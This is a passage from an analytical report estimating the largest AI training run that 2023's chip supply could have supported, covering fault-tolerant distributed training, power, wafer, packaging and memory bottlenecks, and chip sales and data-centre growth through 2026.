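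*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) describes a way to keep a training run going when chips fail. The method divides the chips into independent groups, each of which trains its own copy of the model on different text. The groups regularly send pieces of their models to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived, without waiting for slow or broken groups, and sends the result back. A failure therefore holds up only one group.

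The team simulated this for up to 2.4 million chips, assuming that each chip fails about once a year and that the system takes tens of seconds to adjust to a failure. With 1.2 million chips, one fails about every 26 seconds. The table shows the fraction of the chips' time spent on useful training. The last column shows how much computation 1.2 million H100s could then do in 100 days, if they reached 40% utilisation whenever they were training.

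| Response to a failure | 300,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | Run on 1.2 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop until the chips are repaired or replaced | 57% | 27% | 1.1e27 |
| Stop briefly, then continue on the remaining chips | 80% | 58% | 2.4e27 |
| Keep 16 independent groups running | 98% | 93% | 3.8e27 |

With the first method, quadrupling the chips from 300,000 to 1.2 million increases the size of the run by only 1.9 times. A developer using that method in 2024 would have gained little from the second half-million chips.

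These figures come from a simulation, and the real experiments used thousands of chips, not a million. The assumed failure rate is more than three times Meta's, but the assumed delays are far shorter than Meta's 10 minutes. Although the groups work from slightly different copies of the parameters, the models trained this way did about as well in tests as models trained normally.

Another approach is to have several groups of chips process the same text, so that the results aren't lost if one group fails. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an efficient version of this for up to 600,000 chips. This version cut training time by 40–50% compared with ordinary duplication, but the chips still did two to three times as much arithmetic as they would without any duplication. If the extra work took proportionally more time, utilisation of 35% would fall to 12–18%.

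### Power and training across several sites

A million H100s need about 1.7 gigawatts, and no data centre could supply that in 2024. In October 2025, Epoch AI put xAI's Colossus site in Memphis at 350 megawatts and OpenAI's in Abilene at 240. The million chips would have needed five sites the size of Colossus, so the developer would have had to train one model across several sites.

The usual way to do this is to give each site a full copy of the model, because exchanging gradients once per step takes far less communication than splitting layers between sites. Companies were already doing something similar on a smaller scale. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that Google trained its first Gemini model across multiple data centres, though nobody outside Google knows how far apart they were. It also quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that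 Microsoft had signed more than $10 billion of deals with fibre companies to link its sites.

Epoch AI designed a much larger example, in which 4,800 km of fibre would connect 23 sites beside gas power plants with spare capacity in the eastern United States. The sites would draw 10 gigawatts in total and could complete a run of 5e28 FLOP, about 17 times the central case here, in 100 days. Each training step would take about 5 seconds. A signal would take 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and the whole exchange of gradients would take about 220 milliseconds with very fast links. Even if the chips did nothing during the exchange, the run would take less than 5% longer. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

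Connecting the sites would have been easier for a run on 2023's chips than for Epoch's example, whose 72-trillion-parameter model would require sites to exchange about 14 times as much data per step as a 5-trillion-parameter model would. Distance therefore looks like a minor obstacle for a company that owns its fibre. In May 2025, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart as a test. However, Epoch assumes the chips within each site can already be coordinated, and its design doesn't account for failures.

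Power would still have been scarce. Spreading the chips over several sites would have avoided the need for one very large grid connection, but their total power demand would have been more than half of North America's AI data-centre capacity at the end of 2023. A developer with 15% of the chips would have needed 255 megawatts, which a single site the size of Colossus in 2025 could have handled.

### An estimate that starts from $10 billion

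*Largest AI model (in terms of compute) in 2 years*, a 2023 forum post, asks how large a model someone could train within two years by spending $10 billion on computing. It estimates 1e27 FLOP, about 48 times the compute used to train GPT-4. A hardware engineer wrote the post in about ten hours as a test for a research job.

The post estimates that $10 billion would buy 100,000 to 200,000 H100s. An eight-chip server cost $400,000 to $500,000, so spending the full amount on servers would buy 160,000 to 200,000 chips and leave nothing for buildings or power. At the quoted cloud price of about $5 per chip per hour, the same money would rent only about 76,000 chips for three years.

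The estimate of training compute starts from an estimate for GPT-4. The new run would use ten times as many chips, each three times as fast, and would last 2.5 to 3 times as long. Utilisation would be half as high, at 20%, because nobody had trained on so many chips before. Using 8-bit numbers for part of the arithmetic would add a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together and rounded, these factors give 50 times GPT-4's training compute.

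The formula used here gives a similar answer. Taking the middle of the post's ranges, 150,000 chips and about 320 days, the run would come to

**150,000 × 989e12 × 0.20 × 2.76e7 × 1.5 ≈ 1.2e27 FLOP**

At 35% utilisation for 100 days with 16-bit numbers, the same chips would do only 4.5e26 FLOP. The post's result is higher because its long run and 8-bit arithmetic more than make up for its low utilisation.

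The chip count is the most useful part of the comparison because it comes from prices rather than from sales data or guesses about who bought what. It amounts to 10–20% of the Hopper chips sold in 2023, which is within the range for a single developer and close to what Meta and Microsoft each bought. The final figure is less independent, because the post takes its GPT-4 estimate from Epoch AI and uses the same formula.

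The post gives a 90% interval of 3e26 to 5e27 FLOP near the start, but 3e26 to 4e27 at the end. The author chose both bounds partly by judgement and warned readers not to put much weight on them. With 100,000 to 200,000 H100s, 5e27 would be very hard to reach. Running 200,000 chips at 45% utilisation for 15 months would provide only 3.5e27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. The post's allowance for 8-bit numbers would raise that to 5.3e27.

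The author allows a year before the full run, partly for the chips to arrive and partly for engineers to learn to use so many at once. A run on chips ordered in late 2023 would therefore start in late 2024 and finish in 2025 or early 2026.

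## Supply-chain capacity: how far money could raise compute without new factories

Every Hopper chip Nvidia sold in 2023 would have cost about $31 billion in total, and together those chips could have run almost 130 times as fast as the cluster that trained GPT-4. Producing many more would have been harder because chip makers had enough silicon wafers for up to a hundred times as many chips, but too little packaging capacity and memory to finish them. Expanding packaging and memory production took time as well as money. By 2026, AI companies were running short of wafers too.

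Spending can raise training compute in two ways without new factories. A developer can buy a larger share of the AI chips already in production, which leaves fewer for everyone else. Chip designers can also pay for wafers that would otherwise become phone or laptop processors, which increases the total number of AI chips.

### What 2023's chips cost

At Epoch AI's middle price of $30,700, the 1.006 million H100s and H800s sold in 2023 cost about $31 billion, with a range of $27–35 billion across Epoch's full price range. Jensen Huang's later remarks imply an average of $25,000 a chip, which would lower the total to $25 billion.

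That covers only the chips, because Epoch AI's chip costs exclude the servers, networking and buildings a buyer also needs. Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts chips at 60–70% of capital spending on data centres. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), from the essay series *Situational Awareness*, puts Nvidia's chips at about half the cost of a cluster. At those shares, installing all of 2023's Hopper chips would have cost $44–62 billion.

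*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. It estimates the cost of the training run at $40 million, which covers electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run.

A rough calculation comes close to the $40 million. $800 million for 25,000 chips is $32,000 per chip, including its share of the servers and network. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year as better chips appear, so after two years that $32,000 of hardware would have been worth about $17,000. Over the 95-day run, it would have lost another 8%, or $1,400 per chip, which comes to $35 million for the whole cluster before electricity.

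Aschenbrenner puts the GPT-4 cluster at about $500 million, assuming each A100 costs $1 an hour for two to three years. Installing all of 2023's Hopper chips would have cost 55 to 125 times as much as the GPT-4 cluster, across the two estimates of its hardware cost. If that equipment lost value at the rate Cottier and colleagues assume, a 100-day run on it would have cost $4–5.5 billion before electricity, or roughly 100 to 140 times GPT-4's $40 million.

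No company could easily have paid for all the chips out of one year's budget. Aschenbrenner expected Microsoft and Google to make capital investments of at least $50 billion each in 2024, and Amazon's cloud business and Meta at least $40 billion each, not all of it for AI. A 15–25% share, like those of the largest buyers, would have cost about $7–15 billion installed.

### Spending in Davidson's takeoff model

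*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) describes a model in which developers can expand training quickly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. The model covers "takeoff", the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. During takeoff, training runs grow because developers spend more and each dollar buys more computing. Better algorithms also let developers get more from the same number of FLOP.

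Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, report that spending on the largest training runs grew about 3.2-fold a year over the previous decade, and that cheaper computing added another factor of about 1.3 a year. For takeoff itself, Davidson assumes that spending only doubles each year. It could grow faster if companies or governments recognize AI's economic and strategic importance, and it will slow down once it reaches the limits of their budgets or of the number of AI chips in the world.

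Buying a larger share of existing chips matters most in the fastest scenarios, because developers could expand their training runs without waiting for new fabs. Davidson gives about a 25% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, which is too short to build one. He estimates that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, which would justify much more spending than AI received in 2023. However, he notes that the share of chips used for training cannot keep rising indefinitely, and that the supply chain's complexity makes production hard to expand.

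At the growth rates of the past decade, the largest training run's share of the world's AI computing power would take years to rise from 1% to 100%. If the run's compute grew fourfold a year and the installed stock grew 2.3-fold, the rate Epoch AI estimated for Nvidia's chips, the share would rise 1.7-fold a year and reach 100% after a little over eight years. In a one-year takeoff, a developer would have to make the same increase in months.

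### Why a huge order would cost more than the list price

The $31 billion is the total that many separate buyers paid. A single developer trying to buy all the chips would have had to outbid Microsoft, Meta, Google and everyone else, which would have raised prices. Later shortages raised prices in this way on a smaller scale. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that renting an H100 costs more in 2026 than it did several years earlier, even though much faster chips are now available. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes similar price pressure further up the supply chain.

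A higher bid does not always get more chips. According to CNAS, TSMC reserves capacity for reliable long-term customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case demand from AI companies disappears. TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for extra capacity. Long-term contracts cover much of the remaining capacity.

Investors would probably hesitate as well. Epoch AI argues that they prefer to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and see what each step earns before paying for the next. A single thousandfold increase would bring enormous losses if the returns fell short. Epoch cites Sam Altman's attempt in early 2024 to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, which investors and chip makers met with disbelief.

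These objections make it very unlikely that one developer could have bought the whole year's output. They matter less for a developer raising its share of the chips from 1% to 10% or 20%, since several companies did buy that much.

### How many wafers a million H100s need

A wafer 300 mm across has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, or 87 times the area of an H100 die. Because the dies are rectangular and the wafer is round, only about 63 whole ones fit. Some of those will have defects. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, assume that a wafer holds 64 chips of roughly this size and that 75% of them work. That gives 48 good chips, and elsewhere they use 50. A million H100s therefore need

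**1,000,000 ÷ 50 = 20,000 wafers**

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate world production of leading-edge wafers at about 2 million a year, meaning wafers made with the 5 nm process, the most advanced in mature mass production in 2022. The total comes from reports that TSMC was making 150,000 such wafers a month, plus a guess of 30,000 for Samsung. The million or so Hopper chips of 2023 therefore used about 1% of the world's leading-edge wafers.

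The paper gives Nvidia's share as 0.5%, although it also estimates that Nvidia used 20,000 wafers a year. Nvidia was then selling chips made on both the 5 nm and older 7 nm processes, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubled the total number of wafers in the comparison to cover both. For H100s alone, 1% is the better figure.

By one estimate, chip makers could theoretically produce about 100 times as many AI chips, or 100 million H100s a year, by making fewer iPhone and laptop processors. Together, those chips could perform 3.0e29 FLOP in a 100-day run at 35% utilisation, about 14,000 times GPT-4's training compute. They would cost $3 trillion at 2023 prices.

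Allyn-Feuer and Sanders check the 2 million figure against the number of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on wafers. Each machine processes 160 wafers an hour and runs 84% of the time. A wafer goes through about 20 times, so one machine can handle about 59,000 wafers a year. They say that half of the world's roughly 150 machines could make about 2 million wafers a year, but their inputs give 4.4 million, so the check confirms only the rough scale.

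In 2024, Epoch AI estimated a similar total of 2.2 million wafers a year for TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm processes combined. It also estimated that 2 million H100s would use about 5% of TSMC's 5 nm capacity. By that estimate, the million chips made in 2023 used about 2.5%, which leaves room for a fortyfold increase. The H100 is made on TSMC's 5 nm family of processes, so fortyfold is probably a better limit for that chip than the hundredfold increase.

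Aschenbrenner saw less room to expand without new factories. He estimated that AI chips took up 5–10% of TSMC's leading-edge production in 2024 and would take up about 25% in 2026 and 100% in 2028. By 2030, he expected AI to need four times TSMC's 2024 capacity. His 2024 share is higher mainly because he assumed 5–10 million H100-equivalents that year. At 50 chips a wafer, those would take 100,000 to 200,000 wafers, which is 5–10% of the same 2 million wafers. His chip count looks too high, since Nvidia had sold only about 3.6 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2024.

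In 2023, Nvidia could get more wafers without taking them from other customers. Patel and colleagues reported that TSMC was using less than 70% of its 5 nm capacity because sales of PCs, smartphones and ordinary servers were weak. If that capacity was 150,000 wafers a month, TSMC could have made at least 540,000 more wafers a year, enough for 27 million H100s. Nvidia ordered wafers well before it could finish the chips, and TSMC stored them almost fully processed until packaging became available.

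### Why packaging and memory held production back

Each stack of high-bandwidth memory in an H100 has eight memory dies on top of a die that controls them, joined by vertical connections through the silicon. The stack exchanges data over 1,024 connections at once, compared with 64 for the DDR5 memory in ordinary computers, and its connections are only millimetres long, which saves power.

A circuit board cannot fit that many connections into so small a space, so CoWoS packaging runs them through a slab of silicon called an interposer. Large interposers are hard to make. Chip-making machines can usually pattern an area of at most 26 by 33 mm at a time, and the H100's processor nearly fills that, so TSMC has to join several patterned areas together. An interposer is also only a tenth of a millimetre thick and can crack.

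Most of the demand for CoWoS and high-bandwidth memory already came from AI in early 2023, so when orders for AI chips took off, there were few other customers whose capacity Nvidia could take over. SK Hynix supplied more than 95% of HBM3, the type of memory in most H100s. A million H100s needed 5 million memory stacks, containing 40 million dies.

Packaging capacity grew quickly after that. Epoch AI gives figures for the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of Taiwanese reporting, estimates 130,000 wafers a month for 2026 and gives TSMC's plan for 2028 as 260,000. The 2027 figure comes from market rumours reported in Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

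| Date | CoWoS wafers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 (estimate) | AsiaAI.FYI |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 (rumour) | Chen |
| 2028 | 260,000 (plan) | AsiaAI.FYI |

Capacity more than doubled in 2024 and then nearly doubled in each of the next two years, for a ninefold increase from 2023 to 2026. The number of finished chips rose by less than the number of wafers because newer AI chips are larger, so fewer fit on each wafer.

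Memory supply grew at a similar pace. In 2024, Epoch AI expected the volume of high-bandwidth memory to double or triple that year, mostly because manufacturers were switching production lines from ordinary memory. SK Hynix forecast that demand would then grow 60% a year, while one analyst firm expected production to grow 45% a year until 2028.

### Whether a packaging plant counts as a new factory

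In June 2023, TSMC opened Advanced Backend Fab 6, its largest packaging plant, in Zhunan, Taiwan. The plant covers 14.3 hectares, more than all of TSMC's other packaging plants combined, and has enough cleanroom space for about a million wafers a year across various kinds of packaging. Most of the equipment was still missing when it opened.

Here, "fab" means a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers, so a packaging plant is not a fab, even if TSMC calls it one. The claim that money could raise compute "without new fabs" therefore allows for new packaging plants. "Without new factories" rules them out too, and that claim was false for any large increase after 2023, because production could not have grown much without the Zhunan packaging plant and later plants.

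Packaging capacity is faster to build than new fabs. Chen reports waits of seven to nine months for packaging equipment, whereas a new fab takes years. TSMC can also reuse some equipment from the simpler packaging it does for phone chips, and can send some of the work to other companies. Making more high-bandwidth memory also requires equipment to stack and join the dies, but existing memory fabs can make the dies themselves.

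### How long new capacity takes

Epoch AI estimates how the wait grows with the size of a developer's investment in computing:

| Investment in computing | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
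| $30 billion | Significantly upgrading a fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

Upgrading a fab takes about two years. The machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the fab then has to install them and get most of its chips to work. For a new fab, Epoch starts with about three years of construction, the expected time for TSMC's plant in Arizona, and adds time for permits and preparation.

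Other estimates are similar. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both give three to five years for a new fab, and CNAS gives two to four, sometimes longer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect an order for 100,000 chips to take months to years as Nvidia negotiates for more of TSMC's capacity, and an order for 10 million to require new fabs. The 10 million threshold seems too low for 2023, when TSMC's unused 5 nm capacity could have supplied the wafers for more than 20 million chips.

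The car industry's chip shortage shows how little money can do to shorten these waits. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe how it began in 2020, when car makers cancelled chip orders and then found no capacity left after sales recovered. In 2021 alone, the shortage cost them an estimated $210 billion in revenue. Car makers needed fairly simple chips and made up only about 10% of the chip market, yet supply took about three years to catch up.

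Projects sometimes move much faster than the table suggests. Data centres usually take one to two years to build, but xAI built Colossus in 122 days. A determined buyer can't speed up a fab as much, because it depends on machines that only one company makes.

### Epoch's projection for 2030

A 2024 Epoch AI study estimated how large a training run chip production could support by 2030. Epoch AI assumed that AI chip production would grow 30–100% a year, in line with packaging and memory, while wafer production would grow 5–20% a year. This would give a total of 10 to 37 million leading-edge wafers by 2030, with about a fifth used for data-centre AI chips. At 50 chips a wafer, that fifth would yield 100 to 370 million chips the size of an H100, and later designs would get more computing power from the same area.

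Epoch estimated that one training run could use 100 million H100-equivalents, after allowing for competing developers and for chips that serve users. That was its middle estimate, in a range of 20 to 400 million. Its middle estimate for the size of the run was 9e29 FLOP, with a range of 1e29 to 5e30. The two middle estimates are consistent with the formula used here, by which 100 million chips running at 35% of the H100's 8-bit peak would take about 150 days to do 9e29 FLOP.

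When Epoch considered power, data and communication delays as well as chips, it concluded that runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be possible, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute. It expected power to run short first, followed by chips. It estimated that the United States might have 30 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity by 2030, and that one developer could use 8 gigawatts of that for a run spread over several sites. Its estimates for the run ranged from 2 to 45 gigawatts, or 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP.

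Epoch also considered what would happen if TSMC used its 5 nm and newer processes only for AI chips from 2024 to 2030. That would allow about ten times as much compute, or 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP, if packaging and memory kept up. Even without new fabs, TSMC could therefore supply many more wafers for AI chips than Epoch expected AI companies to use.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that chip production could support a training run with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4's by 2030. That would be 2.1e30 FLOP, over twice Epoch's middle estimate for chips alone and ten times its estimate with every limit included.

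### Which limit applies in 2026

Wafers were easy to get at first, but they became scarce sooner than Epoch's 2024 study expected. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory was. Epoch estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, which are made into processors. These companies could still get more wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers.

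That became much harder in 2026, when most leading AI chips moved to TSMC's 3 nm process at about the same time. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, estimate that AI will take just under 60% of 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares include the ordinary processors and networking chips that go into AI systems. TSMC has no cleanroom space left for more machines, and Chiam and colleagues expect it to fall short of demand for the next two years.

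*TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) reports that TSMC's 3 nm output had reached as many as 175,000 wafers a month by June 2026. If AI took 60% of them, it used about 105,000 wafers a month, five times as many as Nvidia needed for all the Hopper chips it sold in 2023. Much of the hundredfold room for growth that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated had therefore been used up within three years, although the comparison is rough because the 3 nm process came into use alongside the older one.

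Some smartphone wafers could still be used for AI chips. Chiam and colleagues calculate that diverting a quarter of the 437,000 3 nm wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7s. That is only about six Rubins per wafer, compared with 50 H100s per wafer. Rubin is much larger and faster than the H100, and the estimate may also include wafers for the other processors and networking chips in its servers. The extra chips would need more memory and packaging too.

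Memory is also in very short supply. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and newer versions will take four times as many or more. Each AI chip also uses more of it, up from 80 gigabytes in Nvidia's H100 to 288 in its B300. CNAS reports that some ordinary memory prices rose by more than 600% in 2025. This has given manufacturers less reason to switch more production to high-bandwidth memory, because ordinary memory can now earn them as much as high-bandwidth memory does under existing contracts.

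Lower sales of phones and PCs would free up some memory. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free 7% of the world's memory production, equal to nearly 80% of AI's demand for high-bandwidth memory in 2026. But they expect a fall of only 10–15%, which manufacturers have probably already planned for.

AI companies had the money for new fabs, but the manufacturers were slow to build them. TSMC and the main memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, according to CNAS, even as orders for AI chips soared. They had built too much after the pandemic, when customers placed duplicate orders to secure supply. Repeated gluts have also reduced the memory industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the machines to equip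 them.

Sources from 2026 disagree about how scarce packaging is. In March, Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as "tight but easing" and argued that TSMC had no reason to add packaging for wafers it could not make. In July, TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). He was answering a question about competition from Intel's packaging, which gave him a reason to stress how busy his plants were. But in September, Chen (2026) also reported shortages of packaging and of 3 nm and 2 nm wafers in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*.

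Logic wafers and memory are probably the tightest limits in 2026, with packaging close behind. CNAS considers chip production a tighter constraint than power, which was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025. Epoch's forecast that power would be the first limit on a training run in 2030 could still be right, because the fabs that companies are building now may be working by then. In April 2026, TSMC's chief executive said that supply would not meet demand until 2027. SK Hynix's chief executive has warned that the memory shortage could last until 2030.

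## The record since: chip output and training runs from 2024 to 2026

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, roughly 15 times what they sold in 2023. Yet no widely cited estimate for a single training run reaches 3e27 FLOP, the central estimate of what 2023's chips could have supported. The largest well-known estimate, for a 2025 model, is about a sixth of that. A run in 2026 may have passed 3e27 FLOP, but the leading developers no longer publish the numbers needed to check.

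### Chip output by year

The table below adds up the quarterly sales estimates that Epoch AI generated in January 2026. The 2025 figure is the total of roughly 20 million in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), minus the figures for earlier years. The last column assumes 35% utilisation for 100 days, as before.

| Year | Sold that year (million H100-equivalents) | Total sold since 2022 | 100-day run on the year's chips |
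|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 8e26 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.9e27 |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 1.6e28 |
| 2025 | about 13 | about 20 | 3.9e28 |

The increase from 2023 to 2024 is slightly overstated because the data include Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. Raising the 2023 total to 1.4–1.5 million H100-equivalents to account for them reduces the increase from a factor of 4.1 to about 3.7. The companies sold 1.9 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2024, more than in all of 2023 even with the higher 2023 estimate.

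The Financial Times's figure of 1.5 to 2 million H100s for 2024 also proved too low. Nvidia sold about 2.7 million H100s and H200s that year.

There is no full-year count for 2026 yet, but Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Those chips were equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than the world's AI chip output in 2023.

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large sites, some still under construction, represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of deployed AI compute. These figures imply a total of about 44 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. If sales had kept growing at their recent rate, cumulative sales would have been closer to 33 million by the end of June. The 12 million may include capacity that was not yet running, which would inflate the 44 million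 estimate.

### Why additions and stock grow at different rates

Additions are the chips sold in a quarter or a year, which join the existing stock. According to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, 2026), quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 they grew about sixfold. The stock grows according to a different rule:

**growth of the stock in a year = 1 + (additions that year ÷ stock at the start of the year)**

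Additions to the stock of AI computing power rose sharply in 2023 but were still smaller than the stock at the start of the year. Epoch's older series for Nvidia's chips rose about 1.8-fold that year, from roughly 1e21 to 1.8e21 FLOP/s. Additions grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2023, but they added about 13 million H100-equivalents to a stock of about 7 million, nearly tripling it.

The stock would keep growing even if sales stopped rising. With constant sales of 4 million H100-equivalents a quarter, it would grow from 20 million at the end of 2025 to 36 million at the end of 2026 (1.8 times as many) and 52 million at the end of 2027 (1.4 times as many as the year before).

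Some published growth rates blur the distinction between total computing capacity and new sales. Epoch AI presents its figure of 3.3-fold a year as growth in total capacity, but calculated it by fitting a trend to quarterly sales. The trend also starts in 2022 and so includes the surge of 2023, which is probably why the figure is higher than the 2.5-fold rate since 2024.

Growth may have slowed further since then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note some evidence of this but say it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next chip, Rubin, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

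The sales totals include chips that have since broken down or been retired, but this hardly affects the count yet. Chips sold in 2022 and 2023 make up about 8% of the 20 million, so even without them the total would be above 18 million.

One year's output is a reasonable estimate of the total stock only while sales are growing very fast. In 2025, new chips made up about two-thirds of the stock, and the Hopper chips sold in 2023 had fallen to 5% of it.

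### More chips, faster chips and new factories

Faster chips contributed more to the growth than extra chips did. The data go back to 2023 only for Nvidia and Google, so the comparison leaves out other companies.

| Nvidia and Google | October–December 2023 | July–September 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 869,000 | 1.81 million | 2.1-fold |
| Average speed (H100 = 1) | 0.61 | 1.75 | 2.8-fold |
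| H100-equivalents sold | 534,000 | 3.17 million | 5.9-fold |

Faster chips account for about three-fifths of the increase, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the contributions of chip speed and chip number add up. In late 2023 Google was mostly buying the small TPU v5e, and by 2025 it had switched to the v6e, which nearly matches the H100. Its average chip became almost five times as fast. Nvidia's average chip became 2.4 times as fast, and it sold 2.2 times as many.

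Newer chips are faster partly because they are larger, so counting wafers instead of chips would attribute more of the growth to manufacturing. They also draw more power. Nvidia's B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, but its maximum power draw is 1.7 times as high.

No public source breaks down the growth by factory. Given how long fabs take to build, those started in response to the 2023 boom probably added little before 2026, though fabs already under construction in 2023 could have contributed sooner. The fabs of 2023 had more than enough capacity for 2025's AI processors, so the new capacity needed for growth was in packaging and memory.

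### The largest training runs since GPT-4

Few developers have said how much compute their largest models used. Meta is the main exception, and its numbers are modest.

| Model | Chips | Training compute | Share of 3e27 FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 25,000 A100s | 2.1e25 | 0.7% | Leak |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | up to 16,384 H100s | 3.8e25 | 1.3% | Meta's disclosure |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | 32,000, type not stated | about 5e25 | 1.7% | Calculated from Meta's description |
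| Grok 4 (2025) | up to about 200,000 H100-equivalents | about 5e26 | 17% | Outside estimate |

The Behemoth figure assumes 288 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens. Meta announced the model in April 2025 while still training it, so the figure describes the planned run.

Grok 4 comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. The estimate is much less certain than the one for Llama 3, but xAI had enough hardware for a run of that size. By February 2025, its Colossus 1 data centre had the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, which could do 6e26 FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilisation.

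The list stops in 2025 because reliable information stops then, so the missing entries do not show that training runs stopped growing. Epoch AI estimates that the largest language-model runs grow four- to fivefold a year, but warns that it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies know how much compute their leading models used and could publish it immediately.

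In the central case, the ceiling is 142 times GPT-4's compute, or about 3e27 FLOP. If the largest training run grew fivefold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would reach that size around April 2026. At fourfold a year, it would take until about October 2026. One or more of the models released in late 2026 may therefore have used over 3e27 FLOP, but this is an extrapolation and no published measurement confirms it.

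### How large single data centres became

Data-centre sizes give a better idea of how large a training run was physically possible. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The table gives estimates of the largest training run that some of the record holders could support, assuming the usual 100 days and 35% utilisation.

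| Date | Largest data centre | H100-equivalents | 100-day run | Share of 3e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 | 2.4e26 | 8% |
| February 2025 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 6.0e26 | 20% |
| December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 470,000 | 1.4e27 | 47% |
| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 760,000 | 2.3e27 | 76% |
| July 2026 (projected) | SpaceX, Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 3.3e27 | 110% |

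On these figures, no single site before July 2026 could have completed the central-case run in 100 days, and a run started that month would have finished in October. The last row was a projection when Epoch compiled the record. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describes Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026, so it did take the lead, though this does not confirm its exact size.

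Training for longer or in 8-bit arithmetic would make the date earlier. With the 1.6-fold gain Nvidia measured from 8-bit training, Prometheus could have passed 3e27 FLOP in about 80 days, starting at the end of May. Combining sites could have made a run of that size possible much earlier.

Data centers have grown quickly since GPT-4 was trained. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, then the largest, could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size a month. The site could do about 70 in the 90 to 100 days OpenAI needed to train GPT-4.

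That calculation seems to assume high utilisation. With 370,000 H100-equivalents at 16-bit speed, 23 runs a month would take about 50% of the site's peak. At 35%, this single building complex could do 16 runs a month, which is still enough to repeat the training of GPT-4 about every two days.

Lee also expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. By the same method, that would take about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. The more recent record projects sites of roughly that size by the start of 2028, but in Cedar Rapids and at Meta's Hyperion rather than in Wisconsin.

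### Who uses the world's AI chips

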